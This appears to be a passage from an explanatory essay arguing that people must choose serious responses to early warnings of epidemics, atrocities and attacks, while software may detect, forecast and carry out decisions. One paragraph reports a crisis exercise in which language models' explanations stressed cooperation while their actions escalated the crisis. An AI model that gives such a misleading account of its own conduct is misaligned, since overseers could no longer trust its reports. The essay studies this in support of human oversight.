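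The interval is biologically sound if officials find every case. In this epidemic they missed many, since most new patients were not on any list of contacts. Infected people could also travel in from elsewhere. All ten zones with a recurrence bordered a zone with recent cases, although so did five of the other seven. It is not possible to tell from the data how many recurrences were new infections, because some may have been old cases that a laboratory confirmed late or officials reassigned to another zone. The distinction may not matter much to a ministry deciding whether to withdraw a team, as it would have to investigate either way. The preprint recommends first checking the quality of surveillance and the situation in neighbouring zones, then scaling down gradually and reversibly.

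### Panjabi's call for triggers on AI and biology

In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) calls for governments to agree on what would trigger a response before AI contributes to a biological crisis. He describes a night in 2023 when H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi advised waiting, because his team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would signal a real emergency. Officials compared visits to nearby emergency rooms with earlier years and found nothing unusual.

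A strict test like this makes sense before spending billions of dollars on vaccines, but less obviously before briefing a president, which takes a few minutes. By the time anyone can prove sustained spread, the virus may already have infected many people.

Panjabi proposes three new triggers, each with a measure attached.

| Trigger | Measure |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert | Independent testers probe AI models for dangerous abilities before release |
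| Someone orders an AI-designed sequence of concern from a DNA company or runs it through an automated laboratory | Developers build watermarks and tracing into biological design tools |
| AI proves to have greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | DNA companies, remote-controlled laboratories and makers of DNA-printing machines screen more orders |

Panjabi published the proposal on 9 October 2026, three days after President Trump and leaders of large AI companies signed a voluntary accord on such risks. He objects that the accord largely lets companies decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. His own triggers would partly settle that question, but they are much less precise than a river level. Somebody would still have to judge whether AI had "substantially" reduced the need for experience. Most of the measures also have to exist before the trigger can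 work. Without watermarks or tracing, for example, a DNA company might not know that AI had designed a sequence. The proposal is therefore more useful as a list of things to build now than as a plan for responding to an alert. Such a plan would also need to name who declares that a trigger has been met and what that person may then stop or shut down.

### What people settle beforehand

In each of these schemes, people choose what to measure and set the threshold. The schemes differ in how much people still have to decide once that threshold is reached.

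| Scheme | Settled in advance | Left for the day |
|---|---|---|
| WHO's emergency declaration | Who declares, whom they consult, the criteria | Whether the event meets the criteria; what to recommend |
| Bangladesh flood fund | Forecasts, thresholds, sum, activities | Which households the agencies could reach in time |
| Malawi's drought insurance | Type of maize, threshold, size of payment | Whether to correct a mistaken assumption |
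| Pandemic bonds | Diseases, deaths, waiting period, largest payment | How much each country received |
| 21-day interval | Length of the quiet period | Whether to withdraw staff, and how many |
| Panjabi's test for H5N1 | Sustained spread between people | Whether the hospital data showed it; what to tell the president |

The more a scheme settles in advance, the more it matters whether anyone can correct it. African Risk Capacity could revise its model and pay late, because its members wanted the insurance to work. The World Bank could not waive the bonds' conditions when they proved too strict, because payments to poor countries would have come from investors who had bought the bonds on those terms. A fund that spends its own money can let an official add a payment the trigger has missed. It could also let the official stop a payment the trigger has released by mistake, though this would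 bring back some of the delay and political pressure that the trigger was meant to avoid.

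## The argument that people must choose the response

Most rules leave people in charge of serious responses, but the existence of a rule does not show that it is justified. The usual case for keeping people in charge has four premises:

1. Serious responses to a warning, such as quarantines, travel bans, sanctions, evacuations and military force, harm some people in order to protect others.
2. A forecast does not contain the weights for that choice, meaning how much harm to one group is acceptable for the sake of another.
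3. The people who bear the harm have a claim to a decision by someone who can give them reasons and answer for it.
4. AI systems cannot fill that role.

If all four are true, a person must choose the response.

In United Nations University's *From Black Box to Watchtower* (2026), its rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, writes that people cannot challenge, audit or own a risk score they cannot question. In his view, policymakers who act on outputs they do not understand are outsourcing their judgement. Pope Leo XIV said in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI scientists on 30 October 2026, that certain decisions must never be delegated. The English text in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* adds that decisions about life, freedom and force must remain subject to "effective, informed and responsible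 human oversight".

The Pope's two statements make different demands. If software orders a quarantine and an official can cancel it, the decision is subject to oversight, but the government has still delegated it. The four premises are meant to support the stronger demand, that a person make the decision in the first place.

### Harming some people to protect others

Human rights law already treats a quarantine as a harm that needs a justification. The UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions in the International Covenant* (1985) explain when a state may restrict civil and political rights, for instance to protect public health. According to Friedman and Gostin's *Human Rights Principles in Public Health Emergencies* (2023), they have become the chief international standard on the subject. The state must show that a restriction responds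 to a pressing need, is proportionate to its aim and is no more restrictive than the aim requires. If 40 people in a town of 1,000 have been near an Ebola patient and isolating those 40 would stop the virus, confining the whole town violates the principles, even if it would also work.

A stricter test applies when a government suspends rights in an emergency. Each measure must address an "actual, clear, present, or imminent danger", and a mere fear of potential danger is not enough. A small chance of unrest next year would probably fail this test, but a small chance that a sick traveller has Ebola might pass, because that danger, if it exists, is already present. Detecting a possible threat can therefore justify measures that forecasting one at the same probability would not.

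Just-war theory, the traditional ethics of going to war, has similar conditions. Hurka (2014), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, explains that a war is proportionate only if its relevant benefits sufficiently outweigh its harms, and a last resort only if its balance of benefits and harms is better than that of any alternative. On this reading, a government need not try everything else first, because failed diplomacy may give an aggressor time to arm and make the eventual war bloodier.

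There are still two serious objections to using force based on a forecast. McMahan (2007), in *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, notes that if a distant threat is less likely to materialise, the harm it could cause counts for less, so a preventive war tends to be disproportionate. McMahan's main concern is the people such a war would kill. Suppose a country's leaders are secretly planning an attack while its soldiers train as usual, unaware of the plan. The soldiers have done nothing wrong, and that they will probably attack later does not seem to make them legitimate targets now. McMahan tentatively suggests that soldiers who chose to serve share some responsibility for their leaders' plans, but finds this answer incomplete.

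Catholics now disagree about whether just war theory still holds. The Pope's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, calls it "outdated" except for self-defence in the strictest sense, according to Aleteia's *The pope says just war theory is over* (2026). A reply in the Jesuit magazine *America* (2026) argues that the theory's criteria do not become obsolete when governments violate them, just as breaking the Ten Commandments does not repeal them. If the Pope is right, no forecast can justify starting a war, whoever reads it, whereas the traditional view requires someone to weigh the harms.

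The first premise is therefore true of coercive responses, but not of every response. Testing a blood sample again or buying extra satellite images costs money but hurts almost nobody. Doing nothing can also be harmful, because the people under threat may die. Hurka's version of just-war theory gives more weight to harm that an act directly causes than to the benefits it produces. This gives governments a reason to be cautious, but does not excuse them for ignoring people they could have protected.

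### A 7% chance of mass violence

An invented example shows how much depends on the weights. A model gives a 7% chance that militias will massacre 20,000 members of a minority in a border province within three months. That is 1,400 deaths on average. A regional organisation is considering three responses.

| Response | People it would harm | Deaths it would cause | Chance of saving each potential victim | Deaths it would prevent on average |
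|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on the government backing the militias | Poor families and hospital patients across the country | 150 | 25% | 350 |
| Evacuation of the minority's 100,000 members | The evacuees, who would lose their homes and land | 250 | 70% | 980 |
| Military force | Soldiers, militia members and civilians living near their bases | 900 | 90% | 1,260 |

The responses would do this harm whether or not a massacre was coming. In 93 out of 100 such cases, no massacre would have occurred, and the evacuees would have lost their homes needlessly.

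The next table shows the deaths each response would prevent minus its harms, using three sets of weights. A positive number means the response is better than doing nothing.

| Weights | Sanctions | Evacuation | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths count equally, and losing a home counts for nothing | +200 | **+730** | +360 |
| All deaths count equally, and losing a home counts as a hundredth of a death | +200 | −270 | **+360** |
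| As in the second row, but harms the response causes count double | **+50** | −1,520 | −540 |

The forecast is 7% in every row, but each response comes out best under a different set of weights. None of the sets is absurd, and the third follows Hurka's idea that the harms an act causes should count for more. A better model could give a more accurate forecast than 7%, but it could not determine which set of weights to use.

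Some moral rules would also exclude options before any calculation. Someone who accepts McMahan's concern about uninvolved soldiers might reject force even in the second row. The Siracusa Principles would favour offering people transport over making them leave. If half the minority accepted, the offer would prevent about 490 deaths on average and cause 125. Each member of the minority has a 1.4% chance of dying in a massacre (7% of one in five) and could decide whether avoiding that risk was worth losing a home. A voluntary evacuation therefore lets the people who bear the harm weigh it against the risk themselves. Sanctions can't offer that choice because they harm people all over the country to protect a minority in one province.

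### Weights hidden in a recommendation

Software can do more than forecast. Yang, Shan and colleagues, in *AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases* (2026), propose adding decision support to the three existing tasks of surveillance, risk evaluation and early warning. Several AI agents, programs that can plan and carry out tasks, would share the work. In an invented outbreak, one agent notices social media posts about severe coughs and dying poultry, and links them to an unidentified virus in wastewater. Another estimates that each patient could soon infect more than 2.5 others. A third drafts alerts, and a fourth ranks the possible responses:

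1. Close the live poultry markets in the district.
2. Move antiviral drugs from the neighbouring province.
3. Screen travellers for fever at local transport hubs.

These measures affect different people. Closing the markets costs traders their income, moving the drugs leaves the neighbouring province less protected, and screening delays travellers. The ranking is based on the expected spread of the virus and on local resources, neither of which accounts for traders' losses. Putting market closures first without counting those losses in effect gives them a weight of zero. Officials may agree that the closure is worthwhile, but they cannot tell from the ranking whether anyone has considered the traders.

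Yang and colleagues recognise that lockdowns and vaccine priorities are "not solely forecasting problems", and they would make human approval a legal requirement before anyone acts on a recommendation. They also expect the system to gain "gradual autonomy" as confidence in it grows, but do not specify which tasks would become autonomous. Under the second premise, more autonomy would raise few difficulties if the system were searching for signals but many if it were closing markets.

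A developer could try to supply the missing weights by surveying the public or by training a model on governments' past decisions. But someone would have to choose whom to survey, including whether to survey the people abroad whom sanctions harm. A model trained on past decisions would reflect how governments have treated distant victims, including the civilians of El Fasher, and might give their lives very little weight. The second premise therefore holds even for software that recommends a response, because people still have to choose or approve the source of its weights.

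### Reasons, and someone to answer for them

The third premise has support in both law and ethics. Under the Siracusa Principles, people must be able to challenge a state's abuse of a restriction and obtain a remedy. A government that suspends rights must explain its reasons to other states, the legislature must review the need for the measures, and nobody has to accept the government's own judgement as final. Under just-war theory, only a legitimate authority may start a war. A retired general might understand a crisis better than the president but has no right to order an attack. In *Preventive Wars, Just War Principles, and the United Nations*, Lango applies this principle to preventive action by the UN instead of by individual states.

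Governments often fail to meet this standard. People hurt by sanctions cannot vote out the governments that impose them, and Rwandans could not vote out the Security Council members that cut the UN force in April 1994. This weakens the argument as a description of how decisions work today, but the victims may still have had a claim to an explanation. Giving the choice to software would probably make an explanation harder to obtain.

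The fourth premise draws on a debate about the "responsibility gap". Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the makers and operators of a learning machine cannot in principle predict what it will do, so they cannot fairly be held responsible for its actions. Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). If an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime, the possible culprits are its designers, the commander who ordered its use and the machine itself. Sparrow argued that none of them could justly be held responsible, and concluded that using such weapons is unethical because a just war requires someone who can justly answer for the deaths.

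Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps. Applied to a quarantine ordered by software, they would look something like this:

| Gap | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Culpability | People die in a needless quarantine, and nobody is to blame |
| Moral accountability | Nobody can explain to a family why it has to stay inside |
| Public accountability | The minister tells parliament that the system made the decision |
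| Active responsibility | Nobody feels obliged to check whether the quarantine is still necessary |

The responsibility gap is probably narrower for early-warning systems than for weapons. A health minister who lets software choose among three measures knows the measures in advance and can find out how often the software makes mistakes, so the minister would be responsible for accepting those risks. The minister may share responsibility with others, such as the developers and the officials who bought the system, although each can then blame the others.

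Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest another way to close the gap. A person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. Applied to a quarantine, this would settle who should resign after a disaster, but it would not give a confined family any reasons for their confinement, because the person who accepted responsibility did not consider their case.

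AI systems can already produce reasons. Marwala recommends adding models whose rules are written in words, so that an official can trace a warning to the conditions behind it and dispute a poor assumption. Language models write fluent justifications, but Yang and colleagues warn that these must reflect the model's actual reasoning. In one of the crisis exercises with students, the models' explanations stressed cooperation while their actions escalated the crisis. Officials also invent justifications after the fact, so unreliable explanations do not clearly distinguish machines from people.

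The clearer difference is that an AI system cannot resign, pay compensation or go to prison. The Pope opposes changing this by making AI systems legal persons, because their victims would have to confront a "faceless entity". Companies are already legal persons without a conscience, but they have money to pay damages and directors whom a court can question. A future law might require something similar for AI systems. The fourth premise is therefore true under present laws and institutions, but it may not remain true.

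### Would software do better than people who fail to act?

Officials had months of warning about El Fasher and did very little. Yang and colleagues blame bureaucracy and a lack of political will for many missed opportunities to contain outbreaks. Insisting that people choose the response might protect a principle but let thousands of people die.

Suppose a country receives 100 outbreak warnings, of which 10 are correct. Each quarantine confines 10,000 people for a week and saves 500 lives if the outbreak is real. Officials respond to one in five warnings, correct or not, while software responds to all of them.

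| | Lives saved | People confined unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | 1,000 | 180,000 |
| Software | 5,000 | 900,000 |

The software saves 4,000 more lives and needlessly confines 720,000 more people, or 180 for each extra life saved. Many people would think this worthwhile, and it would be hard to tell the families of the dead that human control mattered more.

But if the public accepts this exchange, parliament can order officials in advance to respond to every such warning. The improvement in the example comes from acting more often, not from letting software choose. Software is unlikely to help where the obstacle is a lack of will, since a government that did not want to confront the Rapid Support Forces would not have given a computer the power to send troops. Software also cannot supply missing fuel or protective gear.

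The third premise also applies to inaction. People whom a government leaves unprotected have as good a claim to an explanation as people it confines. A law could require an official to respond to a serious warning within 48 hours or publish the reasons for not responding. The official would still make the choice but could not avoid it by staying silent.

### Setting the weights without deciding each case

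The second premise shows that people must set the weights, but not that they must decide each case. A parliament could vote on how many weeks of confinement are acceptable to save a life, publish the answer, and let software apply it. This might serve the people affected better than an official's discretion would. The Siracusa Principles require restrictions to follow clear and accessible laws and not to be arbitrary. Anyone can check a published formula, and it applies equally to every district, including a politician's own.

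This objection succeeds for some decisions, such as flood aid, where pre-agreed triggers already determine when help is released. It is less convincing for rare and harmful measures, because a formula can only take account of what its designers anticipated. In the massacre example, suppose militias destroy the bridge on the evacuation route, so that evacuating would kill 2,000 people instead of 250. An official who hears about this can drop the plan, but software can do so only if its designers gave it access to that information and a way to use it. A modern AI agent might well detect that the bridge is gone, but if it can also revise the options and assess unforeseen harms, it is no longer just applying weights that parliament chose.

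Comparing alternatives also requires a good list of them. The official might think of an option that no formula included, such as working through a local religious leader whom the militias trust. Partly for this reason, the Siracusa Principles require national authorities to assess the necessity of each emergency measure individually.

### Approval without control

Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The operator shields the technology and its makers from blame, as a car's crumple zone shields passengers from the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Sparrow had noticed a similar unfairness in war. In a passage quoted in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*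 (Danaher, 2017), Sparrow writes that we could insist on blaming the officer who orders an autonomous weapon's use, but we would then sometimes blame officers for actions "over which they had no control".

In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both people aboard. The system had classified the plane as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Leaving the decision to people did not prevent the mistake. An official who receives a ranked list of responses and a button marked "approve" could be in a similar position, especially since experiments show that people tend to rely too heavily on automated recommendations, which is known as automation bias.

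This is a strong objection to a common way of applying the argument, but not to the argument itself. The third premise requires someone who can give reasons, and "the system recommended it" is a weak reason. Marwala makes the same point when he asks for human judgement to be "a genuine safeguard" and not a formality. To make a real choice, officials need time, information from outside the software, knowledge of the alternatives and whom each would harm, and the freedom to refuse without risking their careers. Yang and colleagues also recommend regular exercises without the software, so that staff keep the skill to disagree with it.

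Managers can test whether officials check the software's recommendations before approving them. If an official has approved 500 in a row, either the software is excellent or nobody is checking it. Managers can find out which by adding a few deliberately bad recommendations, with a safeguard that stops anyone from carrying them out. If the official approves those too, the government should admit that the decision is automatic and hold the people who set up the system responsible.

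### Threats that leave no time

Some dangers develop faster than a person can think. Japanese railways brake their trains automatically when sensors detect a strong earthquake, because waiting for a manager's approval would take too long. If this is acceptable, a ban on automatic responses cannot be absolute.

Stopping a train automatically is acceptable because a false alarm delays some passengers and the train can start again within minutes. Most early warnings of conflict and disease concern periods of days, weeks or months, so time pressure is rarely a reason to let a machine decide the response.

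Missile attacks are the hard case because a government has little time to respond, yet the harm is severe and permanent enough to call for caution. A government can partly avoid this dilemma by preparing beforehand. For example, if its forces can survive a first strike, it does not have to retaliate within minutes.

Faster decisions can also make an attack more likely. *Preemption, Prevention and Predation* (Shue, 2005) develops an argument from the economist Thomas Schelling. When states follow a norm against attacking first, each can wait, because its rival probably will too. Once states allow themselves to attack based on estimated risk, each has to fear the other's estimate, and that fear makes an attack more likely. Suppose two countries each program a computer to strike when the chance of an enemy attack passes 50%. If one computer's estimate rises to 45%, the other country has reason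 to raise its own estimate, which pushes the first one higher still. A false alarm could then start a war that neither government wanted, and people would have little time to stop it.

Shue accepts that the argument does not apply to terrorists who are determined to attack whatever anyone else does. Dipert, a philosopher who has defended some preventive wars, reports game-theory simulations in which allowing such wars does not lead to more of them. The results of such simulations depend on how the players judge threats. In *The Ethics of Preventive War*, Chatterjee argues that preventive force should meet a stricter standard than force against an imminent attack, partly because the danger is more likely to be misjudged. Automating the decision to attack would remove a chance to catch those misjudgements.

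### If AI gives better moral advice than officials

The hardest long-term objection is that AI systems may come to make better moral judgements than ministers. Ministers get tired, want to win elections and care more about people like themselves. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans already rated GPT-4o's advice on ethical dilemmas slightly higher than that of the philosopher who writes *The New York Times*'s ethics column. The ratings measured how convincing readers found the advice, not whether it was right. Newer models are much more capable.

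*Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), a summary by the American bishops' conference (USCCB), reports that Pope Leo XIV's encyclical holds that moral judgement involves conscience and personal responsibility, and so "cannot be reduced to calculation". In the published extract *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, Leo adds that AI systems do not judge good and evil. This argument settles the matter only for people who think good judgement requires a conscience, and people saved by a wise decision may not care whether the adviser had one.

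A reply based on legitimate authority needs fewer assumptions. Knowing the best response does not give anyone the authority to impose it. An epidemiologist who understands an outbreak better than the health minister can advise the minister, criticise the minister in public or run for office, but has no authority to lock down a city. Better judgement would not give an AI system that authority either.

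However, some philosophers think good judgement can create authority. Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if people act on the reasons that apply to them better by following its directives than by using their own judgement. On that view, a sufficiently reliable AI system might be a legitimate authority. Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and a democracy might reasonably regard going to war as one of them.

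An AI's value judgments also cannot be tested in the way its forecasts can. Yang and colleagues recommend "shadow testing", in which a system runs alongside the existing one without sending out alerts, so that evaluators can compare its warnings with what happens. Given enough similar cases, this can test the 7% in the massacre example, but not the choice between saving lives and preserving homes, because no later event shows how much weight each should have had. Officials could check whether an AI adviser is consistent, notices victims they overlooked and predicts consequences well. An adviser that passed would deserve a great deal of influence, and a minister who ignored its advice should have to explain why. But passing would not show that it weighs such values better than the public does.

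### Which choices the argument reserves for people

The argument is strongest when a response does serious, irreversible harm to people who have not agreed to it, in a situation nobody foresaw. The encyclical similarly rules out leaving "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. But irreversibility alone is too narrow a test. Someone who loses a job or misses a parent's funeral because of a month-long quarantine suffers lasting harm, even though the quarantine ends.

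| Choice | Must a person decide each case? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Using military force | Yes | It kills people and may start a wider war |
| Imposing sanctions | Yes | They harm people who neither caused the threat nor benefit from the response |
| Forced evacuation or mass quarantine | Yes | It takes away freedom, and the least restrictive option depends on local facts |
| Publicly blaming a state for an attack | Yes | A mistake could lead to retaliation against innocent people |
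| Setting weights and thresholds | Yes, in advance and in public | A forecast does not contain them |
| Closing a market for two days | Not always | The harm is limited, and the government can compensate traders |
| Paying out cash under an agreed trigger | No | People have already set the terms, and a false alarm does little harm |
| Ordering another test or more satellite images | No | It harms almost nobody |

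The table leaves a lot of work to software, which can search for signals, estimate risks, suggest options and predict whom each option would harm. None of the four premises requires a person to repeat that work. Once a person has made a decision, software can also carry it out within the limits that person set.

The cases in the middle of the table are open to debate. A two-day market closure may barely affect a large trader but ruin a family that lives from day to day. A government could automate the closure if it also paid compensation automatically, gave traders a quick way to appeal to a person, and named an official who answers for the system. AP's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* reports that the Pope asked for much the same protections, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm. The closure would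 also have to end after two days unless a person renewed it, because a series of short automatic closures could otherwise add up to a long one that nobody chose.
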